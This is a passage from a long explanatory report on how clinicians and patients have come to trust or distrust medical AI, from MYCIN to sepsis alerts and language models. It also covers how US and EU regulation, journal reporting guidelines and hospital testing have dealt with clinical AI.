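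Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors were less resistant to computers than commonly supposed. Their sample probably made doctors look more favorable to computers than they were, because more than half of the physicians had chosen to attend the course and only 41% of the others who received the questionnaire returned it. Doctors in private practice, who were the majority of American doctors, had lower expectations than academics. Most of the physicians had also never used the programs they were rating. They rated ease of use fairly low in importance, but some of the English doctors who later used the Leeds program found it too slow for a busy day.

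The survey is better evidence of how doctors felt before expert systems failed. It can't show how failure affected their trust, because hospitals had hardly used any of these systems by 1980. Teach and Shortliffe also cite a 1972 survey with supportive answers and a 1979 follow-up with almost identical ones, so attitudes do not seem to have worsened during MYCIN's development.

There is some evidence that physicians' attitudes affect how much they use computers. *Why doctors don't use computers* found a significant effect at one hospital and suggested that attitudes might be a major reason why clinical computing had spread slowly. But the physicians were concerned about matters such as privacy, legal problems and their professional role, which could worry a doctor who had never heard of a failed program.

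### Whether medical failures cut off funding

Investment in AI as a whole shrank in the late 1980s, a period researchers call an AI winter. Medical failures probably did not cause this, because few hospitals had bought an expert system and lost money on it.

The best first-hand account of funding comes from MYCIN's builders, who recall in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that money for extending the program's knowledge was hard to get once the program had become "both large and competent". They do not describe funders put off by a failure. Research funders may have seen little new to discover in adding more rules. This is one group's recollection, and other projects' experiences may have differed.

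Work on medical programs also continued through the AI winter. The eight-centre study of the Leeds program appeared in 1986, and by 1994 researchers could compare four diagnostic programs from different developers. Progress was slow, but the lack of electronic patient data explains much of the delay, whether or not trust declined. The argument that early medical failures set the field back by decades therefore rests on recollection and commentary, not on funding records.

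### How clinicians respond to alerts

Alerts provide much better evidence, because hospital software records how clinicians respond to them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of the warnings that appear when a doctor orders a drug. Across the studies, doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of the warnings. Common reasons were that the doctor planned to monitor the patient or that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. An override is therefore weak evidence of distrust, since the doctor may have considered the warning and disagreed.

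Doctors are right to override many warnings. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, researchers checked 382 drug alerts against patients' records and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had deliberately picked alert types that doctors often overrode, so the share among all alerts was probably higher.

Surveys can show more directly what clinicians think. Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, asked doctors in training at a Pennsylvania hospital about a rule-based sepsis alert. The alert appeared whenever they opened the chart of an adult patient who met its criteria. Of the 80 who knew about the alert, 62 found it unhelpful. The most common complaints were that it appeared for patients who clearly did not have sepsis and for patients already receiving treatment. Of the 67 who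 were dissatisfied with the alert or its accompanying treatment guide, 59 supported the hospital's plan to switch the alert off temporarily.

Only 92 of the 673 trainees invited to the survey responded, and annoyed doctors may have been more likely to reply. But even in this group, which had lost patience with one product, 54% agreed that a well-designed sepsis tool could improve care.

In *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, clinicians who used Epic's sepsis software told interviewers that they often bypassed an alert when it contradicted their own assessment or when they were already evaluating the patient for sepsis. Some dismissed alerts that interrupted urgent work. They liked how well the software fitted into the patient record, but that convenience was not enough to make them follow its advice.

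Reactions to COMPOSER, the San Diego system, were more favourable. *Quantifying Healthcare Provider Perceptions of a Novel Deep Learning Algorithm* (Ramesh, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports 114 responses from doctors, nurses and other staff who had been sent an alert, of which 77% were positive or neutral about its usefulness. That figure is hard to interpret because it counts neutral answers together with positive ones. Several of the researchers had helped develop the system.

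Response rates can be misleading too, because they don't show how quickly clinicians responded. In a small trial described in *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems*, clinicians acknowledged all 48 sepsis alerts they were sent, but the median delay was 102 minutes for alerts sent by pager and 169 minutes for those in the patient record. In sepsis, that is long enough for an early warning to lose much of its value.

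At one hospital, clinicians' distrust of a failed sepsis alert affected the design of its replacement. According to *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, the hospital had overestimated the accuracy of the first alert, a rule-based tool, before trying it. The alert produced so many false alarms that clinicians stopped engaging with it. The developers of the replacement therefore chose a cut-off that would limit false alarms, accepting that it would miss slightly more patients, with a sensitivity of 76% instead of the 80% they had aimed for. They reported the disengagement from experience and did not measure it, but their account fits the surveys.

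*Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health workers' views, also lists false alarms among the reasons for low trust, along with complexity and algorithms that staff could not inspect. It adds that clinicians valued predictions more when the patient's condition was unclear or the alert came with a specific action to take. In all this research, clinicians were judging software they had used themselves. The research supports the claim that a bad alert damages trust in that alert, but it does not show that doctors came to distrust AI in general as a result.

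### Physicians' growing use of AI

Surveys by the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, show that physicians' use of AI grew rapidly after Watson for Oncology's troubles became public in 2017 and 2018. This suggests that the failures did not turn the profession against AI. The figures below come from the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which 1,692 physicians answered in January and early February.

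| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for at least one task in their practice | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| See an advantage for patient care | 65% | 69% | 76% |
| More excited than concerned | 30% | 35% | 37% |

The AMA's summary puts current use at over 80%. That figure includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, so 72% is a better estimate. The 2026 survey also covered 17 kinds of task, up from 15, which may have raised the total slightly.

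Physicians' feelings have changed less than their behaviour. Their use of AI nearly doubled between 2023 and 2026, but the share who were more excited than concerned rose by only seven points, and 40% were equally excited and concerned. Much of the growth was in summarising research and writing notes. Only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis, the job for which INTERNIST-1 and the Leeds program were built, although this was up from 12% in 2024. Doctors may be warier of diagnostic tools because of past failures, or because mistakes in diagnosis are more dangerous than mistakes in paperwork. The AMA did not ask about earlier products, so its figures can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether use would have grown faster without the failures.

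The needs physicians report have also changed since 1980. In the American Medical Association's *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care* (2025), physicians surveyed in late 2024 rated the importance of 21 conditions for adopting AI. A channel for reporting problems ranked first, with 88% calling it important, while understanding a model's inputs and outputs ranked 18th, with 58%. Teach and Shortliffe asked a different question, and 77% of the physicians in the AMA survey said that information about how an AI reached its decisions would be useful. But doctors no longer seem to treat explanations as the main condition for using a program. In 2026, 88% considered it important that a trusted organisation had validated a tool's safety and effectiveness and continued to monitor it, compared with 44% who considered it important whether other physicians they knew were using it.

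### The study behind the "distrust" reports of October 2026

*Doctors distrust tech companies to regulate clinical AI* (Yesil, October 2026) reported that 65.4% of health professionals wanted professional associations to regulate AI, compared with 29% "who trust tech companies". The figures come from *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care* (Rao, Nwokemodo-Ihejirika and colleagues, 2026).

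Rao and colleagues asked respondents who should regulate language models and let them choose several answers. Of the respondents, 60% chose hospitals and other health care organisations, 51.9% chose government agencies and 29% chose technology companies. The question did not ask whether respondents trusted technology companies, and the answers don't measure trust in the companies' software. A doctor can trust a drug company's products and still want someone else to approve them.

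The survey was also old and unrepresentative. Rao and colleagues collected the answers in January and February 2025, about 20 months before the news reports. They invited 22,918 people from a hospital innovation centre's mailing list, and 335 (1.46%) replied. More than three-quarters of those who replied worked in the north-eastern United States, and about one in six was a researcher. Rao and colleagues state these limits clearly. Yesil mentions the unusual sample but not the response rate or the date.

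The survey did find a different kind of distrust, with two-thirds of respondents having no confidence at all in existing oversight of language models. This is more striking because people who join an innovation centre's mailing list are probably friendlier to new technology than most clinicians. But the result does not show whether earlier failures caused the distrust.

### Hospitals' trust in vendors

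Hospitals' purchases are the best available evidence of their trust, and that evidence is mixed. Some hospitals dropped Watson for Oncology, but many were still running the first version of Epic's sepsis model four years after the Michigan study. Those hospitals did not necessarily trust the model, since a hospital that already depends on Epic for its records can leave a model running without making any new decision.

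*Health systems invest billions in AI* (Dyrda, September 2026) reported that senior doctors and nurses at major health systems thought spending on AI was outpacing strategic discipline. They criticised their own organisations' planning as much as the companies selling the products. In the AMA's 2026 survey, 71% of physicians worried about patient privacy when using AI tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools their institution provided. Doctors apparently trust a product more when their hospital has chosen it, which makes the hospital's own checks more important.

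The evidence about investors is even weaker. IBM's sale of Watson Health in 2022 shows only that one company gave up on its business. The billions that health systems are now spending on AI suggest that IBM's loss did not deter others for long.

### Patients' views

Patients are more doubtful than their doctors. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of a representative sample of 3,488 American adults, conducted in June 2026. Sixty percent said they would be uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% said they would be comfortable. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that about one American in four is comfortable with their doctor using it.

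In the Pew survey, 37% expected AI to improve patients' health and 36% expected worse results. The overall shares had hardly changed since 2022, but the views of younger and older adults had moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share expecting worse results rose from 29% to 45%, while people aged 65 and over became more optimistic.

Memories of failed medical products probably don't explain the change among young adults, since older people have had more years to hear about such failures. Pew has separately found that young Americans are increasingly wary of AI in general and worried that it will take jobs, and these concerns seem a likelier influence. Views also differed by income, with a quarter of lower-income adults expecting AI to improve patients' health, compared with 55% of upper-income adults.

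Most patients were open to the use of AI in translation and scheduling, usually with a person checking the result, but 46% wanted it to have no part in decisions on insurance claims. In *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026), 72% said it was extremely or very important that a doctor or other provider tell them when using AI in their care. About half of the adults in the June survey expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, but physicians in the AMA survey expected it to help on balance.

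### When distrust was the right response

Distrust is useful when it matches a tool's actual performance. In one study in the review by Poly and colleagues, experts judged 92% of doctors' overrides appropriate for allergy warnings, but only 12% for warnings about dangerous drug combinations. Doctors who trusted or distrusted all alerts equally would have made mistakes with one kind or the other. All five of the reviewed studies that examined harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events.

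Scepticism about the first Epic sepsis model was justified at Michigan, but it would be less justified for the retrained second version. The Danish oncologists who rejected Watson had first compared its advice with their own, so they had a reason specific to their hospital.

In other cases, people trusted the systems too much. The doctors in Ulaanbaatar had no specialist who could question Watson's advice, and most American clinics kept using the older mammography software despite two large studies that should have warned them.

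## What regulators, journals and hospitals changed

Regulators wrote most of their rules on clinical AI without a particular failure in mind. Congress exempted much decision-support software from FDA review in 2016, before Watson for Oncology's problems became public. Several later rules came after the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model, but officials mostly justified them with general concerns, such as bias or clinicians' tendency to defer to a machine. Since 2025 the federal government has been loosening some of these rules, which leaves hospitals to do more of the checking.

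### The FDA's first software policy

Under a 1976 law, the FDA regulates products intended to diagnose, treat or manage disease as medical devices. In 1987 it published a draft policy on which computer programs this covered. *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* lists the exemptions, which included software for teaching and programs that doctors wrote for their own practice. The broadest exemption was for software that allowed "competent human intervention", meaning a clinician could check the output before it affected a patient. The FDA repeated the policy in a second draft in 1989.

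MYCIN, INTERNIST-1 and the Leeds program would all have qualified under the policy, because a doctor made the final decision. They probably did not prompt it, since so few hospitals used them. The Therac-25 accidents may have had more influence. Faulty software in this radiotherapy machine contributed to massive overdoses in six patients between 1985 and 1987, and no clinician could step in between the software and the patient.

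In 1996 the FDA reconsidered the exemption. Software executives did not know how far the agency wanted to go. In Washington Technology's *FDA Considers Software Regulation* (1996), one asked whether the FDA meant to regulate satellites and modems used in health care. *FDA considers a move to regulate hospital patient information software* quotes an objection from the informatics profession that computerised systems had prevented major adverse events. On this view, the FDA was worried about the lack of regulation rather than any harm that had occurred.

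In 1997 the informatics societies replied formally with *Recommendations for Responsible Monitoring and Regulation of Clinical Software Systems*, written by Randolph Miller, who had helped build INTERNIST-1, and Reed Gardner. The societies wanted the FDA to exempt most clinical software and concentrate on high-risk programs that left clinicians little chance to intervene. Hospitals would set up their own committees to oversee the rest, and developers would adopt a code of good business practice.

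This was a reasonable division of work for an agency with a small budget, but it relied on clinicians to catch a program's mistakes. Later experiments on automation bias, including some with mammograms, showed that even experienced doctors often miss them. The FDA never finalised its draft policy and withdrew it in 2005.

### The four-part test

The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. *Genetic database software as medical devices* connects this exemption with an older one based on competent human intervention.

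Enthusiasm for systems such as Watson probably encouraged the act, which was not a response to a failure. STAT reported in 2017 that IBM had lobbied Congress to exempt such software from FDA regulation.

Software has to meet four conditions to escape regulation as a device, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out:

1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices such as heart monitors.
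2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The third and fourth conditions leave a lot to interpretation, and the FDA read them narrowly in guidance issued in September 2022. It decided that software went beyond supporting a professional if it gave a single specific recommendation, a risk score for a particular disease, or advice for a time-critical decision. The agency's main reason was automation bias, which it considered more likely when a program offers only one answer or the user is in a hurry. The guidance came 15 months after the Michigan study and covered products like Epic's model, but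 the same reasoning would have applied to a sepsis model that worked well.

Makers and some politicians objected. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics including the chairman of the Senate health committee argued that the FDA had added conditions not in the statute and was holding back innovative tools.

The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They found it unusual for the agency to make changes of this size without asking for public comment. The agency was responding to complaints about regulation, not to a failure of the software.

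National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the FDA's new guidance eases enforcement for certain software that recommends only one diagnosis or treatment. The software may still legally be a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the usual device requirements. This makes sense when a patient has only one suitable option, such as a particular antibiotic. Under the 2022 guidance, a developer might have had to add unsuitable alternatives to avoid regulation.

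The agency also deleted a line about time-critical decisions from its explanation of the third condition, and many readers concluded that urgent alerts were now exempt. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that they are not, because the FDA's examples of regulated devices still include software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. CITI Program, which trains researchers and hospital staff, lists stroke and sepsis alerts among the functions that remain devices.

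### A sepsis alert and a treatment recommender under the test

The test gives different results for the two kinds of product that caused most of the problems in the 2010s. The table shows the results for a typical sepsis alert and for a cancer program similar to Watson for Oncology.

| Condition | Sepsis alert | Treatment recommender |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met if the alert uses laboratory results and occasional vital signs, but doubtful if it analyses continuous monitor readings | Met if the program works from written records and test results, not scans |
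| Medical information | Met | Met |
| Supports a professional's decision | Doubtful, because the alert warns of one specific disease | Met if the program lists several options, and the FDA may not enforce the rules if it gives only one |
| Independent review | Not met, because clinicians have too little time to check the basis | Depends on how much the developer explains |

The sepsis alert fails the fourth condition, so it is a device even if it meets the other three. The FDA can require its maker to provide evidence before selling it. But guidance only explains how the agency interprets the law, and the agency still has to enforce that law. Hundreds of hospitals had switched on Epic's model before the FDA published its guidance in 2022.

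A treatment recommender could qualify for the exemption, because a doctor planning chemotherapy usually has days to think. Watson for Oncology might still not have qualified, because IBM kept its scoring method confidential. MYCIN could display the rules behind its questions, which would have helped with the fourth condition, but it advised on meningitis, which can be fatal if treatment is delayed.

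None of the four conditions concerns accuracy. Software that explains every step and leaves the doctor plenty of time can still recommend the wrong drug, and its maker would not have to show the FDA any test results. The exemption relies on users to recognise bad advice, which some of Watson's users could not do.

Newer software makes independent review harder even for specialists. *Genetic database software as medical devices* quotes an early FDA draft that required users to be able to reach the same recommendation on their own. A doctor can do this when the software applies a guideline or a few rules, but hardly when it combines hundreds of decision trees. Some observers therefore doubt that the exemption still matters much for opaque algorithms.

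### The disclosure rule

Health officials tried a different approach with software inside electronic records, using certification. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), in the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies these records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A condition of certification can therefore reach nearly every American hospital, including those using software that the FDA does not review.

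In April 2023 ONC proposed that developers of certified health record software disclose how their predictive models worked. Three ONC officials explained the proposal in *Increasing the Transparency and Trustworthiness of AI in Health Care* (Marchesini, Smith and Everson, 2023). Panellists at a public hearing had said that clinicians needed to know whether a product had been evaluated in their setting and trained on data from patients like theirs. The officials also worried that models could repeat existing biases in care, or give unsafe or ineffective advice to many patients at once.

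The officials did not mention Epic or any other failed product. The Michigan study had appeared less than two years earlier, and Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote it, had called for more regulatory oversight and for open-source models that outsiders could easily test (University of Michigan). The study probably added to the pressure for a rule. But the officials' only comparison with past harm came from banking, where they said information about models had not been enough to prevent damage without good risk management.

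ONC finalised the rule, known as HTI-1, in December 2023, and the requirements for predictive models applied from January 2025. Developers had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied. These included:

- who had developed and paid for the tool
- its intended use and the patients it was meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it had learned from
- how the developer had tested it, and with what results
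- plans for monitoring and updating it.

Developers also had to analyse and manage the tool's risks and publish information about how they did so. Many people called the resulting pages "model cards", and the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared them to nutrition labels in a letter to ONC.

A hospital with such a card in 2017 might have learned that Epic's first sepsis model defined sepsis by billing codes and used antibiotic orders as an input, which would have been a good reason to test the model before relying on it. But the rule did not require anyone at the hospital to read the card, and it set no minimum standard of performance, so a developer whose model performed poorly could comply by disclosing the results.

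### The repeal of October 2026

HHS proposed ending the model-card requirement in December 2025, eleven months after it took effect. HHS (2025) presented the proposal, HTI-5, as a way to reduce the burden on developers and encourage innovation. ONC argued that nobody had demonstrated the cards' clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. This was true, but there had been very little time to demonstrate it.

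The department released the final rule on 26 October 2026. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria but removed only 14, according to *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026). It revised seven others, including the one on decision support, which it changed as proposed. To be certified, developers no longer have to display the source attributes, keep them up to date or manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

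The repeal of the disclosure rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a November report from GAO, Congress's audit office. As of early December, the rule is still in force.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the final rule, summarises ONC's reasons for removing the cards: clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, complying with the requirement discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed the removal. Some replied that the cards' main readers had always been the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety, not clinicians at the bedside.

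That reply is convincing, because a purchasing committee has time to read about training data even if a nurse with an alert on the screen does not. ONC's third reason is weaker, because the FDA does not review software that passes the four-part test. For those tools, the main federal protection left is a 2024 anti-discrimination rule. It requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk that a decision-support tool discriminates against patients, so a model that is equally inaccurate for everyone would not violate the rule.

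### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers AI in all kinds of products and services, and no failure in medicine prompted it. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, two months before the Michigan study appeared, and it came into force in August 2024.

The act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must assess before sale. Existing EU device law requires this assessment for most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so a sepsis alert and a treatment recommender would normally both be high-risk, even though the American test separates them. The act also classifies systems that sort emergency patients by urgency as high-risk.

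Developers of a high-risk system must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records, tell users how accurate the system is and design it so that people can oversee it. Hospitals' duties include monitoring how the system works and assigning competent staff to supervise it. Most of these duties concern how companies build and document a system, and they don't require an outcome trial.

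The requirements for medical devices were due to apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards that developers need in order to comply were not ready. A month later it proposed taking medical devices out of the act's direct requirements and regulating their AI through device law instead. Manufacturers had complained that they would have to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules. The counter-argument is that device law covers training data and human oversight in much less detail, so the change could weaken the requirements as well as simplify them.

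### Reporting guidelines in journals

Medical researchers have written checklists of what a published study should report, and journals can ask authors to follow them. These are the main ones for clinical AI:

| Guideline | Year | Type of study | Examples of what researchers should report |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD | 2015 | Building or testing a prediction model | Who the patients were, how the researchers defined the outcome, how they handled missing data |
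| CONSORT-AI | 2020 | Randomised trials of AI | The software version, how staff obtained its inputs, how clinicians used its output, what errors it made |
| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Early, small-scale use in live care | Who the users were, how the tool fitted into their work, how far they followed its advice, any safety problems |
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Prediction models of any kind, including machine learning | The TRIPOD items, plus fairness between groups of patients and access to data and code |
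| TRIPOD-LLM | 2025 | Studies of large language models | The exact model and date, the prompts, how people judged the answers |

The guidelines were a response to bad reporting across many studies, not to one product. TRIPOD followed reviews showing that readers often could not tell how researchers had built or tested a model. Even so, the guidelines' items closely match the problems with well-known systems. Epic's and Michigan's results differed partly because the two groups defined sepsis differently, and the outcome definition is a TRIPOD item. IBM released 11 versions of Watson for Oncology in one year, so a result without a version number could have applied to any of them. A study that followed DECIDE-AI might have shown early that clinicians often acted before an alert arrived.

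Compliance with TRIPOD has been poor. In *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (2022), Andaur Navarro and colleagues checked 152 studies of machine-learning prediction models and found that the typical study reported only 39% of the applicable items. In *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* (2018), Heus and colleagues had found 44% in 146 publications that predate TRIPOD. The two groups of studies used different kinds of model, so the lower figure does not show that reporting got worse, but it does suggest that publishing a checklist did little by itself.

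Two reviews appear to conflict on how well randomised trials follow the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines. In *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care* (2022), Plana and colleagues found that none of 41 trials met every CONSORT-AI standard. In 38 of them, the researchers had not analysed the system's errors. In *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* (2024), Martindale and colleagues found a median compliance of 90% across 65 trials.

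The results differ partly because of the scoring, since a trial that reports nine items out of ten does well on the second measure but fails the first. The missing items also matter more than a score of 90% suggests. Martindale's group found that researchers often left out the software version and whether others could access it, and nobody can repeat a trial without these details. Only three of the 52 journals that published the trials explicitly endorsed or required CONSORT-AI.

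A concordance study can follow the reporting guidelines in full and still not show whether patients benefit. The guidelines also don't apply to a company that never submits its results to a journal. Epic described its first sepsis model's accuracy in documents for customers, and hospitals bought Watson for Oncology after hearing claims from salespeople and advertisements.

### Testing in hospitals

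Hospitals can test a model on their own patients whatever regulators do. Relying on another hospital's results isn't safe; the cut-offs for Epic's second sepsis model, for example, differed widely between hospitals.

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analyzes a 2023 survey answered by 2,425 hospitals, 65% of which used predictive models. Most of those hospitals got models from the company that supplied their electronic records. Among the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. About a quarter of all the hospitals were therefore using predictive models they had not tested for accuracy locally.

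A later ONC survey found that the share of hospitals using predictive AI had risen to 71% in 2024. About four in five of those hospitals said they evaluated it for accuracy, and about three-quarters for bias. These evaluation rates are much higher than the year before, but hospitals may have counted lighter checks than they did then. Neither survey shows how good the tests were. A hospital that looked at a few dozen alerts and one that ran a six-month silent trial could both have answered yes.

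Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to test models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or had built models of their own. Independent hospitals with little money were less likely to test models and tend to have no data scientists, so they depend most on the supplier's own figures.

Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely. Suppose a hospital admits 5,000 patients a year and 2% of them, or 100, develop sepsis. If a model flags 60 of those 100, its true sensitivity at that hospital could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Checking for bias is harder still. If ten of the 100 patients belong to a minority group and the model flags six of them, the plausible range for that group is roughly 30% to 85%. The hospital would need several more years of data to tell a fair model from a badly biased one.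 Small hospitals could pool their results, but somebody would have to organise and pay for this.

In 2024, after years of criticism of its sepsis model, Epic released a free, open-source tool that hospitals can use to measure a model's performance on their own records, though it presented the tool as support for AI testing in general. The tool saves programming, but a hospital still needs staff who understand the results and have the authority to switch a model off.

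### Review committees and the Joint Commission

Large hospitals eventually began to set up the local oversight committees proposed in 1997. Bedoya and colleagues describe one at Duke University's hospitals in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (2022). Developers need the committee's approval to move a model from development to a silent trial, then to limited use and finally to general use. The committee continues to review models after that. The stages resemble those that MYCIN's builders set out for expert systems.

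In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. It recommends that hospitals:

- set up a formal structure for governing AI
- protect patients' privacy and tell them about AI where appropriate
- keep data secure
- monitor the quality of AI tools after installing them
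- report safety problems confidentially to an independent organisation
- assess tools for risk and bias
- train their staff.

The advice on reporting could help hospitals warn each other about faults in the models they use. They usually have no routine way to do this, and it took an academic paper to publicise the problems with Epic's model. But the guidance is voluntary, and a hospital can ignore it without losing its accreditation. It also doesn't provide money or staff, which the hospitals that don't test their models lack.

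The repeal of the federal disclosure rule will make this work harder. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 source attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large health system can probably insist on that, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power with the supplier of its whole record system.

### Liability for harm

If bad advice from software harms a patient, a court may have to decide whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer is responsible. American courts have little experience with this. The law makes it easier to sue the maker of a defective product than the provider of a service, and software can be seen as a product or a service. FDA regulation strengthens the argument that a program is a product, so exempting a program from the device rules could also make it harder for patients to sue its developer.

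*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an issue brief in which the AMA argues that physicians, developers and health care organisations each have distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. The AMA says physicians should not be expected to protect patients from clinical AI when so much of its development and installation is outside their control.

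The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in sharing the blame, and its brief does not change the law. But its argument is sound for a product like the first Epic model, because a doctor at a hospital using the model could not have known how many sepsis cases it missed, whereas Epic and the hospital could have found out. The argument is less convincing when a doctor follows a plainly dangerous recommendation, such as bevacizumab for a patient with severe bleeding.

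In *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, the AMA also promises to work with regulators, developers and medical societies on standards for evaluating decision-support tools. It wants doctors to have enough information about a tool's sources, and in some cases the strength of the evidence, to make sound decisions. This would be a voluntary replacement for some of what ONC has just abolished.

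### Whether the rules are too strict or too weak

Supporters of deregulation argue that every requirement costs money that developers could spend improving their products, and that small companies find compliance hardest. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the October rule, predicts that fewer barriers will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice. Delaying a good sepsis alert for a year can also harm patients whose sepsis it would have caught earlier, even though nobody can name them.

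There is little evidence for this cost. HHS estimates that the October rule will save $1.55 billion, but Pennic explains that this figure is the sum of about $108 million in savings every year, continued indefinitely and discounted at 7%. It also covers all the changes to certification, most of which have nothing to do with AI. HHS has not shown that the model cards kept any useful tool off the market. Epic's sepsis model and Watson for Oncology both reached hospitals quickly despite a shortage of evidence.

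Critics of deregulation say the gaps in oversight are already too large. In August 2026 The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* argued that the government was about to weaken oversight when it should be strengthening it. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot that shows what checking can uncover. In the pilot, which covers six states, AI helps decide whether Medicare will pay for treatments. The software approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Medicare's checks also led it to send compliance demands to four of the six companies in the pilot. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. The pilot concerns insurance rather than diagnosis, but hospitals would have just as much trouble discovering such errors in a clinical tool that nobody monitored.

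More regulation would not necessarily have prevented the earlier failures. The FDA approved the ImageChecker for mammography, and Medicare paid extra for its use, before anyone had tested it on a large scale in ordinary clinics. A rule requiring developers to test their products in live care, and insurers to wait for the results, would have done more good in that case than a longer list of disclosures, but would also have delayed the software by several years.

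## Language models used by clinicians, 2023–2026

A language model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next, and uses this ability to answer almost any request. Since ChatGPT's public release in late 2022, doctors have begun using such models to write visit notes, summarise charts and research, and suggest diagnoses. Researchers tested these models in randomised trials much sooner than they tested mammography software or sepsis alerts. In these trials clinicians saved a little time and wrote better notes, but the largest trial with patients did not show that more of them recovered.

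### Why language models are hard to validate

The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's first sepsis model knew that Epic had not used their patients' records to build it. Outsiders can't be as sure what data went into a language model, because companies train it on much of the internet and seldom publish a full list of the training data. If researchers test the model on a case from a medical journal, it may already have learned from the published answer. Hospitals can avoid this problem by testing on their own unpublished records.

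A language model's answers are also harder to score. A sepsis model either flags a patient or does not, so researchers can calculate its sensitivity and specificity. A language model may write three paragraphs that contain the right diagnosis, an unnecessary test and no mention of a drug allergy. Multiple-choice exams are easier to mark, and advanced models now match or beat trained physicians on the specialist exam in kidney medicine. But real patients don't come with a list of possible answers, and *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* calls the reliance on such questions a critical limitation of the research.

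When somebody has to grade the text, the result depends on who does it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, used physicians and language models to grade visits to clinics in Kenya. Clinicians with AI help made 13% fewer treatment errors by the physicians' grading and 22% fewer by GPT-4.1's.

The Leeds program could give only seven diagnoses, so its developers could check its record on each. A doctor can ask a language model about any disease or drug, in any wording, and good results on one task are weak evidence about another. The answers also depend on the instructions that the hospital's software sends with each question. In Kenya, the engineers controlled the frequency of urgent warnings mainly by rewriting those instructions. A hospital therefore has to test the whole system, not only the model.

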